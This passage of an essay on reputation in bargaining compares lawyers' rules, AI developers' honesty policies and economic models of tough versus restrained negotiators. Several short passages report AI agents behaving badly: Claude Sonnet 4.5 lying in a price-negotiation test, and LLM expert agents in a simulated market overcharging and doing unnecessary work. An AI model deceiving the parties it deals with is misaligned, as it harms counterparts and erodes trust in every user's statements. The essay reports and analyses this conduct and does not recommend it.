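Lying further divides the interests of the user and the developer. A lie may win one user a slightly larger share, but when the same model is on both sides, another user loses that amount, so the developer's users gain nothing as a group. If buyers learn that the model lies, every user's honest statements lose credibility, even if that user never asked for a lie. Someone selling one bicycle will hardly notice this, but a company that negotiates every week under its own name has a reputation to protect,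 so its interest is much closer to the developer's.

A developer with millions of users can also refuse any one of them more easily than a lawyer can refuse his biggest client, though this may not be true of its largest corporate customers. But a user benefits from the developer's reputation only if the counterpart believes that the user's instructions don't change the model's conduct. Gilson and Mnookin noticed a similar problem with large clients who say they "hire lawyers, not law firms", because the other side can then no longer rely on the firm's reputation when judging each lawyer.

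The counterpart's agent must also keep track of whom it is dealing with. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents do well when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals. An agent that can't treat others as lasting peers will be slow to reward another's good record.

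Competition for users pushes developers to build agents that serve the individual user. According to Clubic, agents in the book trades that were told to look after everyone accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. A user who could tell the two apart would pick the ruthless agent. Anthropic conceded after its first experiment that people with weaker agents might not realise they were losing out, so a developer could perhaps build some restraint into its agents without driving users away. Whether it should do so without telling them is a separate question, since they would get worse deals.

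### Rules about what an agent may say

Professional rules limit what a client can ask of a lawyer. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most American states have adopted in some form, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. The official comment adds that a lawyer generally has no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side, and that under accepted conventions of negotiation, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as material facts. A lawyer can therefore usually say "my client won't take less than 90" when the client would take 70.

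Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, is stricter. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and misleading impressions made from true statements count as deception. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests, and it can still hold out for 99. It may treat other AI agents with suspicion if they turn out to be hostile.

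OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, gives the user more say. In its 2025 editions, a model dealing with others on a user's behalf should not deceive them on its own initiative. If the user instructs it to, some morally justified deception may be permissible, such as bluffing in a negotiation.

Here is how I read the three on the seller's statements.

| What the seller's agent does | Model Rule 4.1 | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
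|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to name her lowest price | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Says she won't go below 90, when she would take 70 | Usually allowed | Forbidden | Possible if she asks for it and it is justified |
| Invents a rival bid of 92 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Same test, probably harder to pass |

A written rule doesn't show how an agent behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied often in *PieArena*'s price case, and although it came out before the January text, a buyer would still be sensible to want newer measurements before relying on the rule. Brokers already face outside checks. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers note that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. That test would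 protect the principal, but counterparts would need one that measures lying.

If a buyer knows that an agent reliably refuses to bluff, and it says it can't go below 84, he has good reason to put *q*, the probability that the limit is real, well above 20%, and he pays. The seller gets the benefit of a tough agent without showing anyone her mandate, though she must accept losing the sale if he refuses. If the agent bluffs on request, the buyer has to guess how many sellers ask it to. Once he thinks that more than four in five of those who claim a limit of 84 would really take 80, he refuses them all, and sellers whose limit really is 84 lose their sales.

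## Whether markets reward restraint or aggression

A seller whose agent never goes below 84 does well or badly depending on whether buyers who know this can go elsewhere. A buyer who needs a part only she makes has to pay her price or go without. A buyer with a choice can go to a seller who settles at 80. He has even more reason to avoid a seller with a record of lying about her goods, since he can't tell in advance how much he will lose from the next lie.

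### How many deals a tough agent can afford to lose

An agent that takes 0.6 of each surplus earns more than one that takes 0.5 only if it closes more than 83% as many deals (0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83). That is why the agent fixed at 84 could lose at most one buyer in six without earning less. An agent that takes 0.9 needs to close only about 56% as many, though it will probably also drive more buyers away.

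When customers return, a small rise in the rate at which they leave can cancel the tough agent's gains. Suppose a buyer who gets an even split has a 10% chance of leaving for good after each purchase, so he makes ten purchases on average. The tough agent earns a fifth more per purchase, so it earns more overall only if its buyers leave after fewer than 12% of purchases. A principal would need records of thousands of purchases to tell 10% from 12%, and in the meantime the tough agent would look better on every deal.

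A seller with one item and a steady stream of buyers has much more room to hold out for a better price, because a refusal only delays her sale. If waiting for the next buyer reduces her gain by 10%, asking for 0.6 beats accepting 0.5 as long as more than one buyer in three agrees. A house seller in a busy city is close to this position, but a firm that wants to supply every customer it meets loses a sale with each refusal.

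### Markets where either side can look for someone else

Compte and Jehiel showed that good enough alternatives remove the reason to pose as stubborn. In a market, though, the alternative to one seller is usually another seller, who may be just as stubborn. Atakan and Ekmekci therefore derive the value of the alternative from the market in *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets* (2014).

In their model, new buyers and sellers keep arriving and are paired at random to bargain over a surplus. Either party can give up and wait for another partner, or leave the market with almost nothing. A few people on each side are obstinate types who insist on a fixed share. Nobody can see how a partner behaved in earlier talks, so anyone pretending to be obstinate has to convince each partner within a single meeting.

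When more buyers than sellers enter the market, some buyers must leave without trading, or their number would grow forever. Buyers leave only if staying is worth almost nothing to them, so a buyer who meets a seller will accept whatever share an obstinate seller leaves. Ordinary sellers know this and pose as obstinate. If the obstinate sellers insist on 0.6 of the surplus, the price is about 84. If some insist on 0.9, ordinary sellers copy them, and the price is about 96.

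The sellers' scarcity raises the price only because of the obstinate types. Without them, two equally patient parties would split the surplus at a price of 80 however many other buyers were waiting, because a buyer and seller who have met can exchange offers faster than either could find somebody new. Atakan and Ekmekci find that the obstinate types also make the market more efficient in this case, because buyers who expect less from a meeting form a shorter queue.

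The result is worse when equal numbers of buyers and sellers arrive. Suppose 5% of sellers and 2% of buyers are obstinate, and ordinary people refuse to deal with them. Ordinary people would then trade only with each other, one seller to one buyer, but 98 ordinary buyers would arrive for every 95 ordinary sellers. The extra buyers would accumulate until searching was worth so little that buyers preferred to accept an obstinate seller's terms. So some ordinary people always end up trading with obstinate ones, and others gain by imitating the obstinate.

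If the obstinate types on both sides demand 0.6 of the surplus, neither side can expect much more than 0.4 from being in the market, so at least about a fifth of it is lost to delay and broken-off talks. In Abreu and Gul's two-person model, the bargainers avoid nearly all of this loss when obstinate types are very rare. In the balanced market the loss remains however rare they are, unless they make up exactly the same fraction of both sides.

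### A firm that meets one claimant after another

Some counterparts can't switch to another bargaining partner. A person injured by a product, for example, can claim only against the company that made it. Lee and Liu (2013), in *Gambling Reputation*, study a firm that faces a series of such claimants, each of whom bargains with it once. The firm resembles the chain store that meets one rival after another, except that a refusal leads to court, and later claimants learn something about the firm from the verdict.

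Suppose that a court would award each claimant 100 on average if the firm's defence is weak and 40 if it is strong, and that going to court costs the claimant 15. Only the firm knows which defence it has. Later claimants can see past verdicts and settlements, but not the demands that the firm refused. If a claimant thinks there is a 75% chance the defence is strong, he expects an award of 55, or 40 after his costs. So once claimants are more than 75% sure the defence is strong, they ask for 40, and the firm pays.

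A weak firm that has not reached this point can settle with the current claimant for 85, but that would reveal its weakness, and every later claimant would demand 100. It may do better to refuse, go to court and hope for a few lucky verdicts, which Lee and Liu call gambling with reputation. When claimants' beliefs about the firm fall in a middle range, the firm refuses every demand, and only verdicts change those beliefs. The more patient the firm, the wider this range and the more often the parties pay for a trial.

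The gamble usually fails for a firm with a weak defence. If claimants start out 30% sure that the defence is strong, Bayes' rule implies that such a firm can make them 75% sure at most one time in seven.

Lee and Liu's example is the drug company Merck, which at first refused to settle and contested every case. It lost the first in 2005, with a verdict of $253 million, then won most of the others over the next two years. It settled a further 27,000 cases for $4.85 billion, or about $180,000 each, far less than experts had predicted. Merck gained a reputation for being likely to win in court, which a company can't get through stubbornness alone because it doesn't control the verdicts.

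### Patent suits and proxy fights

Patent owners also deal with people who can't choose a different counterpart. When an engineer leaves for a competitor, she takes knowledge with her, and her new employer risks a lawsuit from the old one if it uses some of that knowledge. *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement* (Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis, 2009) examines whether a firm can reduce this leakage by being known to sue. Later research on the American semiconductor industry found that inventors were less likely to move to another firm in the industry if their employer had a record of patent suits, and that the record also affected which inventors left.

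Each suit costs the firm money, but part of the return comes from deterring people it never has to sue. The firm's reputation is therefore for retaliation more than for holding out over a price. That reputation may also hurt recruiting, since an engineer choosing her first employer can still go elsewhere.

An activist investor buys shares in a company and asks for changes, such as new directors. If the board refuses, the investor can start a proxy fight, a campaign to persuade the other shareholders to vote the directors out. Both sides spend heavily on such a fight, so boards would like to know which investors will start one. Travis Johnson and Nathan Swem (2021) estimated a model in which activists approach one company after another, and found that those with a reputation for proxy fights obtain more settlements. A board can't avoid these activists because it doesn't choose its shareholders,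 and people who want an activist to manage their money have good reason to seek out one with this reputation.

### Buyers who come back

A buyer who has a choice and buys often can make overcharging expensive. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's pricing program that deals repeatedly with a buyer's purchasing program. The two programs use different information to estimate what the item is worth to the buyer. The buyer's program rejects any price above a cap, which is set to leave the buyer at least a fixed share of the estimated value. If the buyer can tell who made an offer above the cap, the offer damages the relationship even though the program rejects it. The damage reduces the seller's profit from later deals and fades gradually.

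In one of Xie's numerical cases, scaled up here, the item costs the seller nothing and is worth either 100 or 300 to the buyer. When the seller's information points to 300, she can ask for 129, which the buyer's program will always accept, or for 236, which it will accept only if its own information also points to 300. That happens 74% of the time, so the higher price earns 174 on average, against 129 for the lower one. In the other 26% of cases, her offer is 107 above the most the program will accept. If the buyer can trace the offer to her, her profit from the next deal falls by more than 60%, and the damage then shrinks by 22% with each deal. Once these later losses are included, the higher price is worth asking only if she values each deal at less than about four-fifths of the one before it.

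So a seller who expects many more deals with the same buyer holds back without a rule requiring it. Xie also finds that this restraint disappears if she cares only about today's profit or can return under a new name. An AI agent that trades under a disposable account can easily return under a new name, unlike a company with a brand.

The paper is pure theory, but Xie cites two field experiments that bear on it. In one, personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% compared with the best uniform price. In the other, Anderson and Simester studied customers who had recently paid more for an item that the firm later discounted. Showing them deeper discounts reduced their later orders by 14.8% over 28 months, with the largest effect among the firm's most valuable customers. If toughness reduced an agent's deals by the same percentage, taking 0.6 of each surplus would earn it about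 0.51 for each deal that an even-handed agent closes, barely more than the even-handed agent's 0.5. The comparison is rough because the experiment tested discounts, not bargaining.

A restrained seller can also go over the cap by accident. Suppose both programs have instructions to leave the buyer 20% of the item's value. The seller's program estimates the value at 110, so it asks for 88. The buyer's program estimates it at 100, so it accepts nothing above 80. There is no sale, and the relationship suffers as it would have if the seller had been greedy.

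Xie proposes giving the buyer's program evidence it can check, showing either what the seller's program knew or which pricing rule it followed. In another numerical case, when buyers can't check the seller's rule, she prices as high as she can and the buyer sets a strict cap. When they can, she keeps to a restrained price, the buyer relaxes the cap, and her profit rises by 29% before the cost of providing the evidence. Such evidence shows others that she could have asked for more, so they don't mistake her restraint for weakness. But evidence can also help a seller justify a higher price, which may leave the buyer worse off.

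### Two audiences and one score

People who might hire an agent want to know what it obtains for its side, while the people who will bargain against it want to know whether its statements are true and how much it will leave them.

Suppose a marketplace lists three agents. The first is truthful and takes 0.6 of the surplus, the second takes 0.6 by lying, and the third is truthful and takes 0.4. Principals who look at results prefer either of the first two to the third. Counterparts prefer the third, then the first. No single score can produce both rankings, because when the surplus is fixed, a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. Ranking agents by counterparts' ratings would recommend to principals the agent that concedes the most, while ranking them by results would tie the honest hard bargainer with the liar.

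Adding honesty to the score doesn't solve this. If half of the score were for truthfulness and half for the share left to the counterpart, the third agent would get 80 out of 100, the first 70 and the second 20. The second agent deserves its low score for lying, but would get it only if someone caught the lie. The first agent was truthful and still loses points for doing what its principal hired it to do. *PieArena*'s reputation score has the same fault, since its judge marks down ultimatums as well as lies.

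Real raters seem to penalize firmness too. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) cites a field experiment on eBay in which sellers who did not share the gains from trade equitably received significantly less feedback than those who did. At the time, a trader's eBay score was the number of people who had rated her positively minus the number who had rated her negatively. A hard bargainer therefore missed out on a point when a buyer left no feedback, even if everything she had told him was true.

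A marketplace could serve counterparts and principals better by reporting separately how often an agent's checkable statements proved false, how often it kept its agreements, and how often its talks ended without a deal. Counterparts could judge the agent's honesty by the first two, and principals could consider the third alongside the prices the agent obtained.

### Ratings that sellers could punish

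Counterparts' ratings also have to be candid, and those on eBay were not. Until 2007, buyers and sellers could rate each other, and the site published each rating immediately. Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. When both sides left a negative or otherwise problematic rating, the seller's came second more than 85% of the time. Sellers also responded faster to negative ratings, with a median of 0.8 days compared with 3 days for positive ones.

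A retaliatory negative rating hurt the buyer because about two-thirds of traders both bought and sold, and one score covered both roles. The rating also stayed in the seller's public history, where other dissatisfied buyers could see that the seller retaliated against complaints. Many buyers apparently kept quiet. Two-thirds of the rated users had a perfect record, although another study, by Dellarocas and Wood, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. Sellers' readiness to retaliate was making ratings a less reliable guide to their honesty.

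Bolton and colleagues compared two remedies. Under one, the site would reveal ratings only after both sides had submitted them or the rating period had ended. Under the other, buyers could leave an extra, detailed rating that the seller couldn't answer. They tested both on 192 students in a laboratory market, where a seller auctioned an item and then decided what quality to deliver.

Under the old rules, the students realised 47% of the possible gains. Adding a one-sided rating raised that figure by 27%. Hiding the ratings raised it by 16%, though this increase could have been due to chance, and people rated each other less often. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the old rules and about an 80% chance under either change. The same score was more informative to buyers when sellers had less power to punish them for unfavourable ratings.

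eBay adopted the one-sided rating in 2007. When a buyer openly rated a seller as negative, the seller answered with a negative rating 47% of the time. When a buyer gave the lowest detailed marks but an openly positive rating, the seller did so only 0.4% of the time. Among buyers who gave the lowest detailed marks, about 15% still left a positive public rating, presumably to stay out of trouble. Bolton and colleagues report that well-rated sellers then sold more of what they listed and poorly rated ones less, but eBay asked them to keep the underlying data confidential, so outsiders can't check this.

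The detailed rating had four questions, on the accuracy of the description, the seller's communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. A buyer could give a seller full marks for accuracy and low marks for shipping charges, which partly separated honesty from greed.

If AI agents rate each other, the old problem of retaliatory ratings could easily return, since a program can answer every bad rating within seconds. The remedy would be the same, as long as the marketplace, not the agents, controls when ratings appear.

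### Whether AI agents act on a record

An agent's record restrains it only if counterparts use that record, and the first experiments with AI agents have produced mixed results. *Diagon* (2026) describes a test market in which agents hire one another for tasks and can underpay for the work. Pairs of agents that repeatedly hired each other were far more common than expected by chance. Agents with a good record of paying also tended to end up richer, though causation may run both ways, since an agent with more money can more easily pay in full.

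*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examines markets like car repair, where an expert knows what the customer needs and can do too little work, do too much, or charge for work he did not do. When customers had reputations to go by, experts intended to overcharge less often, by about 2 percentage points with default instructions and about 12 points with instructions that favoured efficiency. But experts instructed to favour efficiency did more unnecessary work when reputations were available. The paper concludes that repeated dealings barely restrained the experts' dishonesty overall, because the AI customers did not enforce honesty.

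A principal whose agent behaves like these customers would gain by instructing it never to return to a seller that has cheated. The gain to others might be larger, since sellers behave better only when enough buyers follow such a rule.

### Where each reputation pays

The table sets out which reputation pays, depending on whether counterparts can see an agent's record and whether they can deal with someone else.

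| | Counterparts can go elsewhere | Counterparts cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **They can see the record** | Restraint pays if the agent expects many more deals | Toughness and retaliation pay, up to the point where counterparts do better by refusing |
| **They cannot see it** | Toughness pays the side that is scarce, and wastes surplus when the sides are even | Neither reputation can form, and patience and skill decide the price |

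Honesty helps a seller with both kinds of buyer, so it doesn't belong in just one column. But it helps only where others can later find out whether a statement was true and the agent keeps its name long enough for that discovery to matter.

Most firms have some customers who could leave and some who couldn't, and the proportions can change. A seller who insists on a price of 84 does well while almost none of her buyers have an alternative. If a competitor then opens and more than one buyer in six can go elsewhere, she would earn more at 80 and would like to be known as reasonable. But the buyers who left know her from years of refusals, and they will learn of a lower price only if they come back to ask.
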